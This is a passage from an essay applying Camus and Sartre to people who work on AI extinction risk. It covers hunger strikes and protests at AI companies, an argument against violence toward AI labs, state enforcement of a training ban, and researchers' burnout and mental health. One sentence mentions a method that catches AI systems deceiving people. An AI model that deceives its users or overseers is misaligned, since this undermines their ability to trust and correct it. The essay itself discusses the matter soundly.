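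Camus had taken part in history himself, editing an illegal newspaper under the German occupation. In his reply, quoted in Partisan Review (1952), he said Jeanson could dismiss *The Rebel* only by showing that history has "a necessary meaning and a final outcome". Only someone who knows that violence will lead to universal freedom can justify what it does to its victims, and Camus thought nobody could know this. Partisan Review reports that he also accused Jeanson of wanting people to revolt "against everything but the Communist Party and the Communist State". Its contributor thought Sartre had done little more than repeat Jeanson's arguments.

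Sartre answered the point about history by saying that the problem was to give history a purpose, not to discover one. This fits his philosophy and frees him from having to predict a happy ending. But without that prediction, nothing could justify the killing in advance. If the just society depends on what free people choose later, as he had told the Marxists in 1945, then a revolutionary who kills today causes certain deaths for a society that can only be hoped for.

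Sartre's principles allowed nearly any means against an oppressor. In a 1961 preface to Frantz Fanon's *The Wretched of the Earth*, he wrote that when a colonised man kills a European he gets rid of an oppressor and an oppressed man in one shot. Camus's principles were stricter, but he could find nobody to adopt them. In January 1956, during the Algerian war of independence, he went to Algiers and asked both sides to agree at least to spare civilians. A crowd outside shouted for his death, neither side accepted the truce, and he said little in public about Algeria for most of his remaining years.

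The argument about clean hands continues among people who work on AI risk. An engineer who joins a leading company to make its systems safer can argue, as Sartre did, that people must join a struggle to influence it. A researcher who refuses to work there may feel better, but her refusal alone makes no one safer. Camus's argument applies most directly to the people who run these companies. Some of them accept a risk to everyone alive because they expect their systems to cure diseases and end poverty, which is very close to the bargain he rejected in 1946.

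### Hunger strikes, blockades and a vigil

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist and father of two, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop what they were doing. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, according to Morgan (2026), who later interviewed him for the online magazine UnHerd. The press covered the strikes, but neither company responded.

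A hunger strike fits Camus's articles of 1946 better than almost any other protest, because it sets an example and the physical harm falls only on the protester. Kaliayev gave his life in exchange for one he had taken, whereas Reichstadter's hunger strike took nothing from anyone. It is harder to say what the strike achieved, since companies can ignore a hungry man for a month if they think they are saving the world or that a rival will overtake them. Camus's opposition to suicide would also count against fasting to the death, which Reichstadter did not do.

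Reichstadter had helped found Stop AI, which wants a permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained the doors shut. Pause AI, where he met his co-founder Sam Kirchner, forbids such tactics and tells its members to obey the law. In February 2026 Reichstadter was awaiting trial with another Stop AI member over protests at OpenAI, and the group hoped the jury would be the first to hear evidence about the danger of extinction. Someone who breaks a law openly and then explains herself to a jury still treats other people as open to persuasion. Chaining doors needs more care because the people inside may have to get out.

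In November 2025, Morgan reports, Kirchner fell out with the rest of Stop AI over its plans to talk less about extinction. He hit the group's new leader, Matthew Hall, who had refused to give him access to the group's money. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but the group expelled him, and he disappeared. A member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Three months later he was still missing. Stop AI knew of no specific threat, and these events don't establish that he planned an attack.

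Stop AI publicly repeated its commitment to non-violence. At the end of the year it held a vigil outside San Francisco City Hall, where a speaker asked people to pray for every human life, including the lives of those who work at AI companies. The speaker disagreed deeply with what they were doing but called their lives "sacred and important too". Camus wouldn't have prayed, but the speaker was making the argument of *The Rebel* in simple terms. The speaker was also kinder than Reichstadter, who described a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race in his statement at the end of his strike. In 1946 Camus was struck by the good will of nearly everyone whose ideas were leading to disaster, and his description probably fits most AI engineers better than Reichstadter's does.

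### Does the limit hold if everyone may die?

Outsiders often ask why people who think AI may kill everyone don't attack the laboratories, and contributors to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have debated this too. The question deserves an answer because the arithmetic that justifies the researcher's work seems to justify violence as well. Her project lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth 8 million lives in expectation. Someone might claim that an attack that killed three people would lower the risk by as much. That person would be weighing three adults against millions, much as Stepan weighed two children against thousands.

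The claim is wrong, first, because the attack would be very unlikely to lower the risk. The company would replace the dead within weeks, and its rivals would carry on. The fact that someone else would do his work is a poor excuse for an engineer to continue it, but a strong reason not to kill him. The attack would also damage the most promising ways of stopping the danger, which depend on politicians meeting researchers, rival governments signing treaties, and colleagues trusting the careful people inside the companies. After a murder, a company could describe all its critics as dangerous, and many people would believe it.

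Suppose that an attack had a one in ten chance of slowing development enough to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and that otherwise it discredited the campaign for a treaty and raised the risk by 0.05 points. On average the risk would change by

0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × 0.05 = +0.035 percentage points,

which is 2.8 million additional deaths in expectation. These figures are invented, and the chance of one in ten is generous. But they show that an attacker could kill three people and make extinction more likely, even if he was right about the danger.

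He would also have good reason to distrust his own judgement. Suppose that violence would in fact do harm, and that 100 frightened people each consider it separately. If each has only a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

When any one member of a group can act alone, the person who acts is likely to be the one who has made the biggest error. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. If ninety-nine equally worried people have looked at the same facts and decided against violence, the hundredth should take that as evidence that he is wrong.

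Yudkowsky gave a similar answer in "death with dignity", where he expected readers to worry about what desperate people might do. He wrote that he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and that in real life no such action would. He thought that people who propose one have usually imagined only how it goes well.

This consequentialist case is strong, but it depends on facts that could in principle be different. A philosopher can invent a situation in which one murder is certain to save everyone. Someone who thinks only consequences count then has to allow the murder, while someone who thinks murder is absolutely wrong has to forbid it and let everyone die. Most people find both answers hard to accept.

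The absolute case against violence starts from the researcher's own accusation that the companies impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. An attacker would impose death itself on people who never agreed to it, in the name of a principle that forbids this. The engineers are also among the 8 billion people he says he is trying to save. If he may sacrifice them because his cause is important enough, the head of a company who believes in his own cause may sacrifice others.

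Camus allows killing only under strict conditions, and violence against AI companies doesn't meet them. An engineer is not a tyrant, and a fire or a bomb may kill a cleaner. Most importantly, people can still strike, resign, sue, vote and bargain over treaties instead. Someone who insists that every alternative has already failed is treating an 80% probability as 100%, which is a leap by Camus's own rule.

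The two arguments against violence work better together. The consequentialist argument is enough in practice to rule violence out, but it depends on a calculation, and the people most tempted by violence are frightened, often isolated, and likely to get the calculation wrong. A rule against even considering violence protects them and everyone near them from a mistake they couldn't undo. The rule might give the wrong answer in some imaginary situation, but nobody has good reason to think they are in one.

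### Force by governments

Governments raise a different problem, because laws and treaties ultimately rest on force. In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large AI training runs. He said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. Many readers took this as a call for violence. He replied that he meant lawful and predictable force by states and had never supported attacks by individuals.

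Announcing a rule in advance makes a real difference, because everybody then has the chance to obey it, and if the rule works nobody drops a bomb. Camus wanted a world parliament whose laws would have authority over governments, so he can't have objected to all enforcement. But he also argued, in the articles translated in the magazine *politics*, that people must refuse to risk a world war even for a lofty and necessary end. He was weighing that war against happiness or justice. If AI might kill everyone, both risking war and refusing to risk it could lead to mass death, and his comparison no longer gives a clear answer.

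Camus's preference for agreement still helps. If the United States, China and the other countries with large data centres signed a treaty and let inspectors in, enforcing it would be close to what he hoped for. A strike by one country on another that had never agreed to the ban would be much closer to what he feared. To support such a strike, the researcher would have to be very sure that a nuclear war was less likely than the catastrophe the strike was meant to prevent, and nobody's p(doom) is reliable enough to justify that confidence.

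### Anger

People can be angry and still be non-violent. The commenter who defended anger against Mayer's peace with doom had a point. A person who has made peace with the danger may plan well, but somebody still has to ask the companies what gives them the right to create it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley whom Morgan quotes, isn't at peace with it. He says governments are letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

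Camus would have taken the commenter's side, with a reservation. He kept emotion out of the politics articles until the last one, because he thought only reason could defeat a bad argument. In that last article he admitted that no programme can do without "our powers of love and indignation", but he wanted people to understand what they were doing and not be carried away. In Stockholm he praised those of his generation who knew how to die for truth and liberty "without hate".

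Indignation at what people do can end when they stop, but hatred is directed at the people themselves, so a person who hates the engineers will find it hard to welcome one who resigns. The researcher can be as angry as she likes with a company that skips a safety test. But she may need one of its employees to tell a regulator about it, and he is unlikely to approach her if he thinks she hates him.

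## Does the stance help people keep working, and when does it do harm?

Nobody seems to have tested whether Camus's or Sartre's outlook helps people who work on existential risk. A simple test would be to give 100 researchers a short course on *The Plague* and another 100 a course of the same length on something else, then compare how the two groups felt a year later and how many in each were still working. For now, the evidence consists of a survey of people in the field, trials of related therapies in cancer patients, and what a few people have written about themselves.

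### What people in the field report

In 2026 Clearer Thinking, which makes self-improvement tools, invited people who worked or had worked on problems such as AI safety and animal welfare to answer an anonymous questionnaire. Each question received between 60 and 110 answers. Rodriguez (2026) asked the organisation's founder about the results in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

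The most common complaint was trouble switching off after work, which 68% reported. About 60% had imposter syndrome, and nearly as many had some experience of burnout. Guilt affected 56% and anxiety 54%. Only 29% ticked an option that combined depression with hopelessness, and 22% ticked fear of death. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, but 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

Camus wrote for people who can't see the point of going on, but more than twice as many of the respondents had trouble stopping for the day. If these figures are typical, he addresses the less common problem. Someone who already believes that her work matters enormously may need permission to rest more than another reason to work.

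The figures may not be typical. Even if the 80 respondents had been a random sample, the share in the field as a whole could easily have been 20% or 38% rather than 29%. People also chose whether to answer, and those who were struggling may have been keener to talk about it. Greenberg had no comparison group either. When the journal *Nature* surveyed 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in all fields, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Many junior people in AI safety, like postdocs, move from one short fellowship to the next, which would be stressful even if AI were harmless. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, written by a psychotherapist, describes patterns peculiar to the field among clients, of which pessimism about AI is only one. Insecure work and problems specific to the field may both contribute to the distress.

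Some respondents said their anxiety went down once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the questionnaire had no option for people whose mental health had improved. This is the survey's best evidence for something like revolt, because these people felt better when they acted even though the danger was as great as before. But people who felt worse may have left the field, and a questionnaire is less likely to reach them.

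Greenberg's own advice is close to Camus's, but it concerns someone who, unlike Sisyphus, might succeed. He describes a patient who will probably die within a year but can slightly improve her chances. He thinks she does best if she stops fighting the fact that she may die and still does everything she can to survive. He calls this acceptance and stresses that it does not mean giving up.

Greenberg also gives a reason to be careful with lucidity. In *The Myth of Sisyphus* Camus wants people to keep the absurd constantly in view, and a researcher who treated the danger from AI the same way might read every alarming post about it. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time such reading only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. He has a friend who is afraid of flying and flies regularly, but only after checking the weather repeatedly, so the friend never learns that flying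 is safe without the checking. The comparison is imperfect because AI may really be dangerous, but reading about it at midnight doesn't make anybody safer. The researcher can know that the probability is 80% without thinking about it all evening.

### Trials of existential therapy

Some psychotherapists use ideas from existential philosophy to help people face death or a loss of meaning. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* (Terao and Satoh, 2022) names Camus and Sartre among the philosophers behind this tradition. The review found nine such therapies tested in randomised trials with people who had advanced cancer or were near death. *Insights in Psychological Therapies*, an editorial that summarises the review, reports that four of the nine improved patients' existential or spiritual wellbeing, but that there were very few studies.

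The effects can be fairly large. *Spanish Adaptation of Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy for Participants With Cancer*, the plan for a new trial, cites a meta-analysis by Dietrich of a therapy that helps cancer patients find meaning in their lives. Dietrich reports effect sizes of 0.81 for meaning in life, 0.60 for quality of life, 0.50 for depression and 0.47 for anxiety. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. An improvement of 0.5 would move a patient from the middle of the group to doing better than about 69% of it. The trial's planners consider these results consistent with an earlier meta-analysis of existential therapies by Vos and colleagues.

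None of this shows that reading Camus would help the researcher. The patients had planned sessions with trained therapists, who, unlike a book, could notice if someone had stopped sleeping. The patients were also facing their own deaths, and most had families who would outlive them. And finding more meaning in life doesn't show that a patient could do a demanding job for ten years.

The therapies also differ from Camus in their aims. Several help people find or make meaning, whereas *The Myth of Sisyphus* is about living without an answer to the demand for it. Camus would not have objected to a patient finding meaning in her garden or her grandchildren. But if a therapist encouraged her to believe that the cancer had happened for a reason, he would have called it a leap. A successful trial might even count against him if the patients who felt better were those who had made such a leap.

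Doctors and nurses during COVID-19 are a closer comparison, because they kept working against a danger they couldn't end. But if a survey taken at one time found that the nurses who saw the most meaning in their work also burned out least, it couldn't show why. Meaning might have protected them, exhaustion might have made the others' work seem meaningless, or some hospitals might have had enough staff to make the work both more meaningful and less tiring. None of these explanations would involve Camus's ideas.

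### Readers of "death with dignity"

Self-reports can show that a reaction happens, but not how common it is. One reader of Yudkowsky's post wrote that it had "literally brought me to tears" and asked how to live with the idea that humanity is doomed. The reader guessed that this idea hurts 10% to 40% of AI researchers pretty badly, but admitted to not knowing much about them.

A climate activist in the same discussion replied that some members of their movement had become too depressed to act, and that the movement came to see this as one of the main threats to its work. It set up trainings and task forces, and members began asking which activities gave them energy and which wore them out. The activist said this was working, and that people did not need optimism to find the kind of hope that makes them act. Camus would have liked that remark. But the activist gives much of the credit to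 the trainings, which a researcher reading alone at home doesn't have.

Others found Yudkowsky's idea useful. One defender compared it to the attitude of soldiers who face terrible odds and decide to fight to the last breath instead of telling themselves that a miracle will save them. He or she thought everyone should try the mindset for an hour or two, and saw little risk because people who find it harmful won't use it. That is too optimistic, since people can't unread a post, and someone who is already depressed may go back to the bleakest things she has read because they seem the most honest.

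Distress can also pass. Another commenter read Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect failure, at 21, then spent nearly a year burned out and wept at night, imagining superintelligent machines taking away everyone they loved. At 24 the commenter works on AI safety, calls this life "deeply rewarding", and tells frightened readers that fear is a transitional state. Part of the commenter's comfort comes from believing that people's kindness will echo in the AI systems that replace them, a comfort Camus would have rejected. People who never got over their fear are less likely to write such comments.

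### Getting used to losing

The stance can go wrong when expecting to lose becomes part of how a person sees herself. She began by facing bad odds honestly, and her friends admire her for it. Someone brings her a plan that might work, such as a dull amendment to a bill that has the votes to pass. She can quickly explain why it won't be enough, and she is probably right, since hardly anything is enough on its own, but she has stopped asking how much it would help.

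A researcher in this position can usually say why each new proposal will fail but can't remember when one last changed her plans. She may also notice that she thinks hopeful colleagues are naive before hearing their reasons. She could make a habit of saying what would have to be true for a proposal to succeed before criticizing it, or ask a colleague with a lower p(doom) to choose which proposals she looks at.

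Camus isn't wholly to blame for this, because *The Plague* contains a good example of how to avoid it. When Grand falls ill at Christmas, Rieux injects him with serum and tells Tarrou that he won't live through the night. By morning Grand's fever has gone. Rieux was wrong about what would happen, but he hadn't let his expectation decide the treatment. Earlier that evening, though, he had burned the manuscript of Grand's novel at Grand's request, so Grand has to start again from memory.

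### Missing a high p(doom)

Pessimists often say that they would love to be wrong. Violet Hour, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, believes them up to a point. A person who predicts disaster would gladly learn that it isn't coming, provided that her prediction was reasonable when she made it. She would find it much harder to learn that she had reasoned badly. Good news can also imply that her projects were less valuable, or her community less perceptive, than she thought. Violet Hour doesn't claim that pessimists reason worse than other people, and people have plenty of incentives to believe cheerful things too, but a gloomy belief can also be convenient to keep.

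Only a small bias is needed to do a great deal of damage. The researcher's 80% means that the odds of catastrophe are 4 to 1. Suppose that in one year she hears five pieces of good news and five pieces of bad news. Each piece of good news is twice as likely if humanity is going to survive, each piece of bad news is twice as likely if it isn't, and they are all independent. They cancel out, so she should still be at 80%. But if she accepts the bad news and finds some reason to dismiss the good, the odds double five times:

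4 × 2⁵ = 128,

or 128 to 1, which is a probability of about 99.2%. She would feel that she had followed the evidence all year, and nothing she accepted would have been false.

If a colleague shows her that a new method catches AI systems deceiving people, and she feels irritated before she has found anything wrong with the method, she may have come to need the danger. It would help her to write down, before an experiment, which result would lower her p(doom) and by how much. She could also make sure she has something in her life that the good news wouldn't take away.

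### "I'm just doing my job"

For Rieux, decency means doing his job, and he sometimes works twenty hours a day. This makes sense in an epidemic that lasts less than a year, in a town with too few doctors, but the researcher may have to keep going for ten years or more. One respondent to Clearer Thinking's survey wrote that because the need is practically unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Another swung between frantic work and deep burnout, during which they got nothing done.

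Greenberg thinks of what a person produces as time multiplied by efficiency and by the importance of the work. Suppose that the researcher goes from 45 hours a week to 60, and is so tired that she gets a quarter less done in each hour. Then

60 × 0.75 = 45,

and she has given up fifteen hours a week for nothing. If she kept to 45 hours and moved to a project that mattered twice as much, she would double what she achieves. But long hours leave her little time to look for such a project, so overwork can keep her in a badly chosen job. She may also feel that anyone who works this hard must be doing something important.

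A researcher who can say how many hours she worked last month, but not what those hours changed, should probably re-examine her choice of project. Guilt often keeps people from doing this. Sartre thought remorse had no place in responsibility, but he is little help to someone who feels guilty every time she sits down to dinner. Rodriguez admits that some of her own guilt comes from feeling special, as if she were one of the few people who could make the difference. She thinks it is more accurate to say that she plays a part, and that a few extra hours this week will not save the world. In *The Plague*, Grand also plays a part, working two hours an evening.

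Rest can help people keep working, though some distrust advice to rest because it is pleasant to hear. Olympic athletes, as Greenberg points out, don't train at full effort every day, and people don't take this as a sign that they don't care about winning.

### Philosophy instead of treatment

The most dangerous mistake is to treat depression as an insight. Depression often makes a person feel that nothing is worth doing, and she can easily read *The Myth of Sisyphus* as confirmation. She may then spend months trying to decide whether life has meaning, when the feeling comes from a change in her health.

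Greenberg says that people can recover without settling such questions about the universe. In behavioural activation, an effective treatment for depression, patients list things they used to enjoy, such as seeing friends. They predict how much they will enjoy each one, do it even if they expect to enjoy it very little, and then write down how it went. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted, which helps break the cycle of feeling low, staying at home and feeling lower.

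There is far more evidence that psychotherapy helps with depression than that reading Camus does. *Is there an excess of significant findings in published studies of psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis of 149 studies of psychotherapy for depression, gives an average effect size of 0.65, which would leave the average treated patient better off than about 74% of the comparison group. Results varied a great deal and were better in studies that compared treatment with a waiting list, so the real benefit may be smaller, though probably not by enough to make a novel a reasonable substitute for treatment.

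*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that people in this field usually burn out from lack of hope, not overwork, and that medication, exercise or meditation are unlikely to fix burnout with that cause. The survey suggests otherwise, at least for medication. Of the things they had tried, respondents were especially likely to name therapy, medication and talking to friends and family as most helpful. These are self-reports, not trial results, but they are a good reason not to rule out medication.

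The same writer usefully suggests that people who feel hopeless about AI ask whether they feel hopeless about other things too. If they also no longer enjoy food, music and their friends, their estimate of the risk probably isn't the cause. They can't diagnose themselves this way, but they can take it as a reason to see a doctor. Camus's essay argues against suicide, but it is no help in an emergency. Anyone thinking about suicide should tell a doctor, a crisis line or someone who can stay with them, that same day.

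Some people in the field avoid therapy because they expect a therapist to tell them that their fears are irrational. Greenberg thinks this can happen. In cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and behaviour, patients often list the evidence for and against a frightening belief, but a researcher who has studied AI for years has already done that. She can tell the therapist at the first session that she wants help living with the 80%, not a debate about it. If the therapist won't agree, she can find another. Philosophy may still be useful to her as a supplement to therapy.

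### When to stop

Rambert had good reasons to want to leave Oran, and Rieux respected them. People who work on AI risk also need to know when leaving is the right decision.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum advises people who are cramming technical knowledge about AI out of fear to stop, "walk away from the front lines" and deal first with the problem of being human. The writer says they may still be useful elsewhere, perhaps more so, and adds that people are responsible for results, not effort. This is good advice for someone whose fear makes her read without learning. But a commenter was right to question where the front lines are. If the most important task now is to persuade companies and governments to halt, as the commenter thinks, then a person who gives up technical research to campaign for a treaty is still on the front lines.

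Some people should leave the field or cut back. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* says that a person who concludes, after careful thought, that her work is too unlikely to help should stop doing it. In that case her low mood is a response to a real problem with the work. It also reports anecdotally that many people took weeks or months off and came back to exactly the same problem. Rest helps people who are tired, but it doesn't make their project more useful.

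Another LessWrong commenter wrote that if failure were inevitable, Yudkowsky should set the work aside and produce as much love and joy as possible in the time left, which is how most people have always lived. This seems right. If nothing could lower the risk or delay the catastrophe, the researcher would have no reason to spend her last years in an office unless she enjoyed it. Unlike Sisyphus, she could stop and spend the time with her family.

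The commenter didn't believe that failure was inevitable, and at an 80% chance of catastrophe it isn't. But a 20% chance that humanity survives doesn't show that her own work is useful. Her project may contribute nothing to that chance, or somebody equally good may be waiting to take her place, and in either case she could leave without making anyone less safe. If instead her project lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and nobody else could do it, she has a very strong reason to stay, and an equally strong reason to look after her health so that she can.

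Even then she may decide that she has given enough. Rodriguez chose to have a child, though part of her thought she should be working 80-hour weeks, and she describes grieving for the life that part of her wanted. She didn't persuade herself that motherhood would make her more productive. Greenberg thinks this honesty is healthier than justifying every friendship and holiday by its effect on one's work, and that people who neglect some of their values for too long tend to feel them more and more strongly until they burn out.

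The researcher shouldn't decide whether to leave in a week when everything looks hopeless, or in one when she feels she could work for ever. She could decide in January what she needs to achieve by the following January, and ask a friend outside the field to go through it with her then. If she then decides to leave, she will still be well enough to finish her notes and train her successor.
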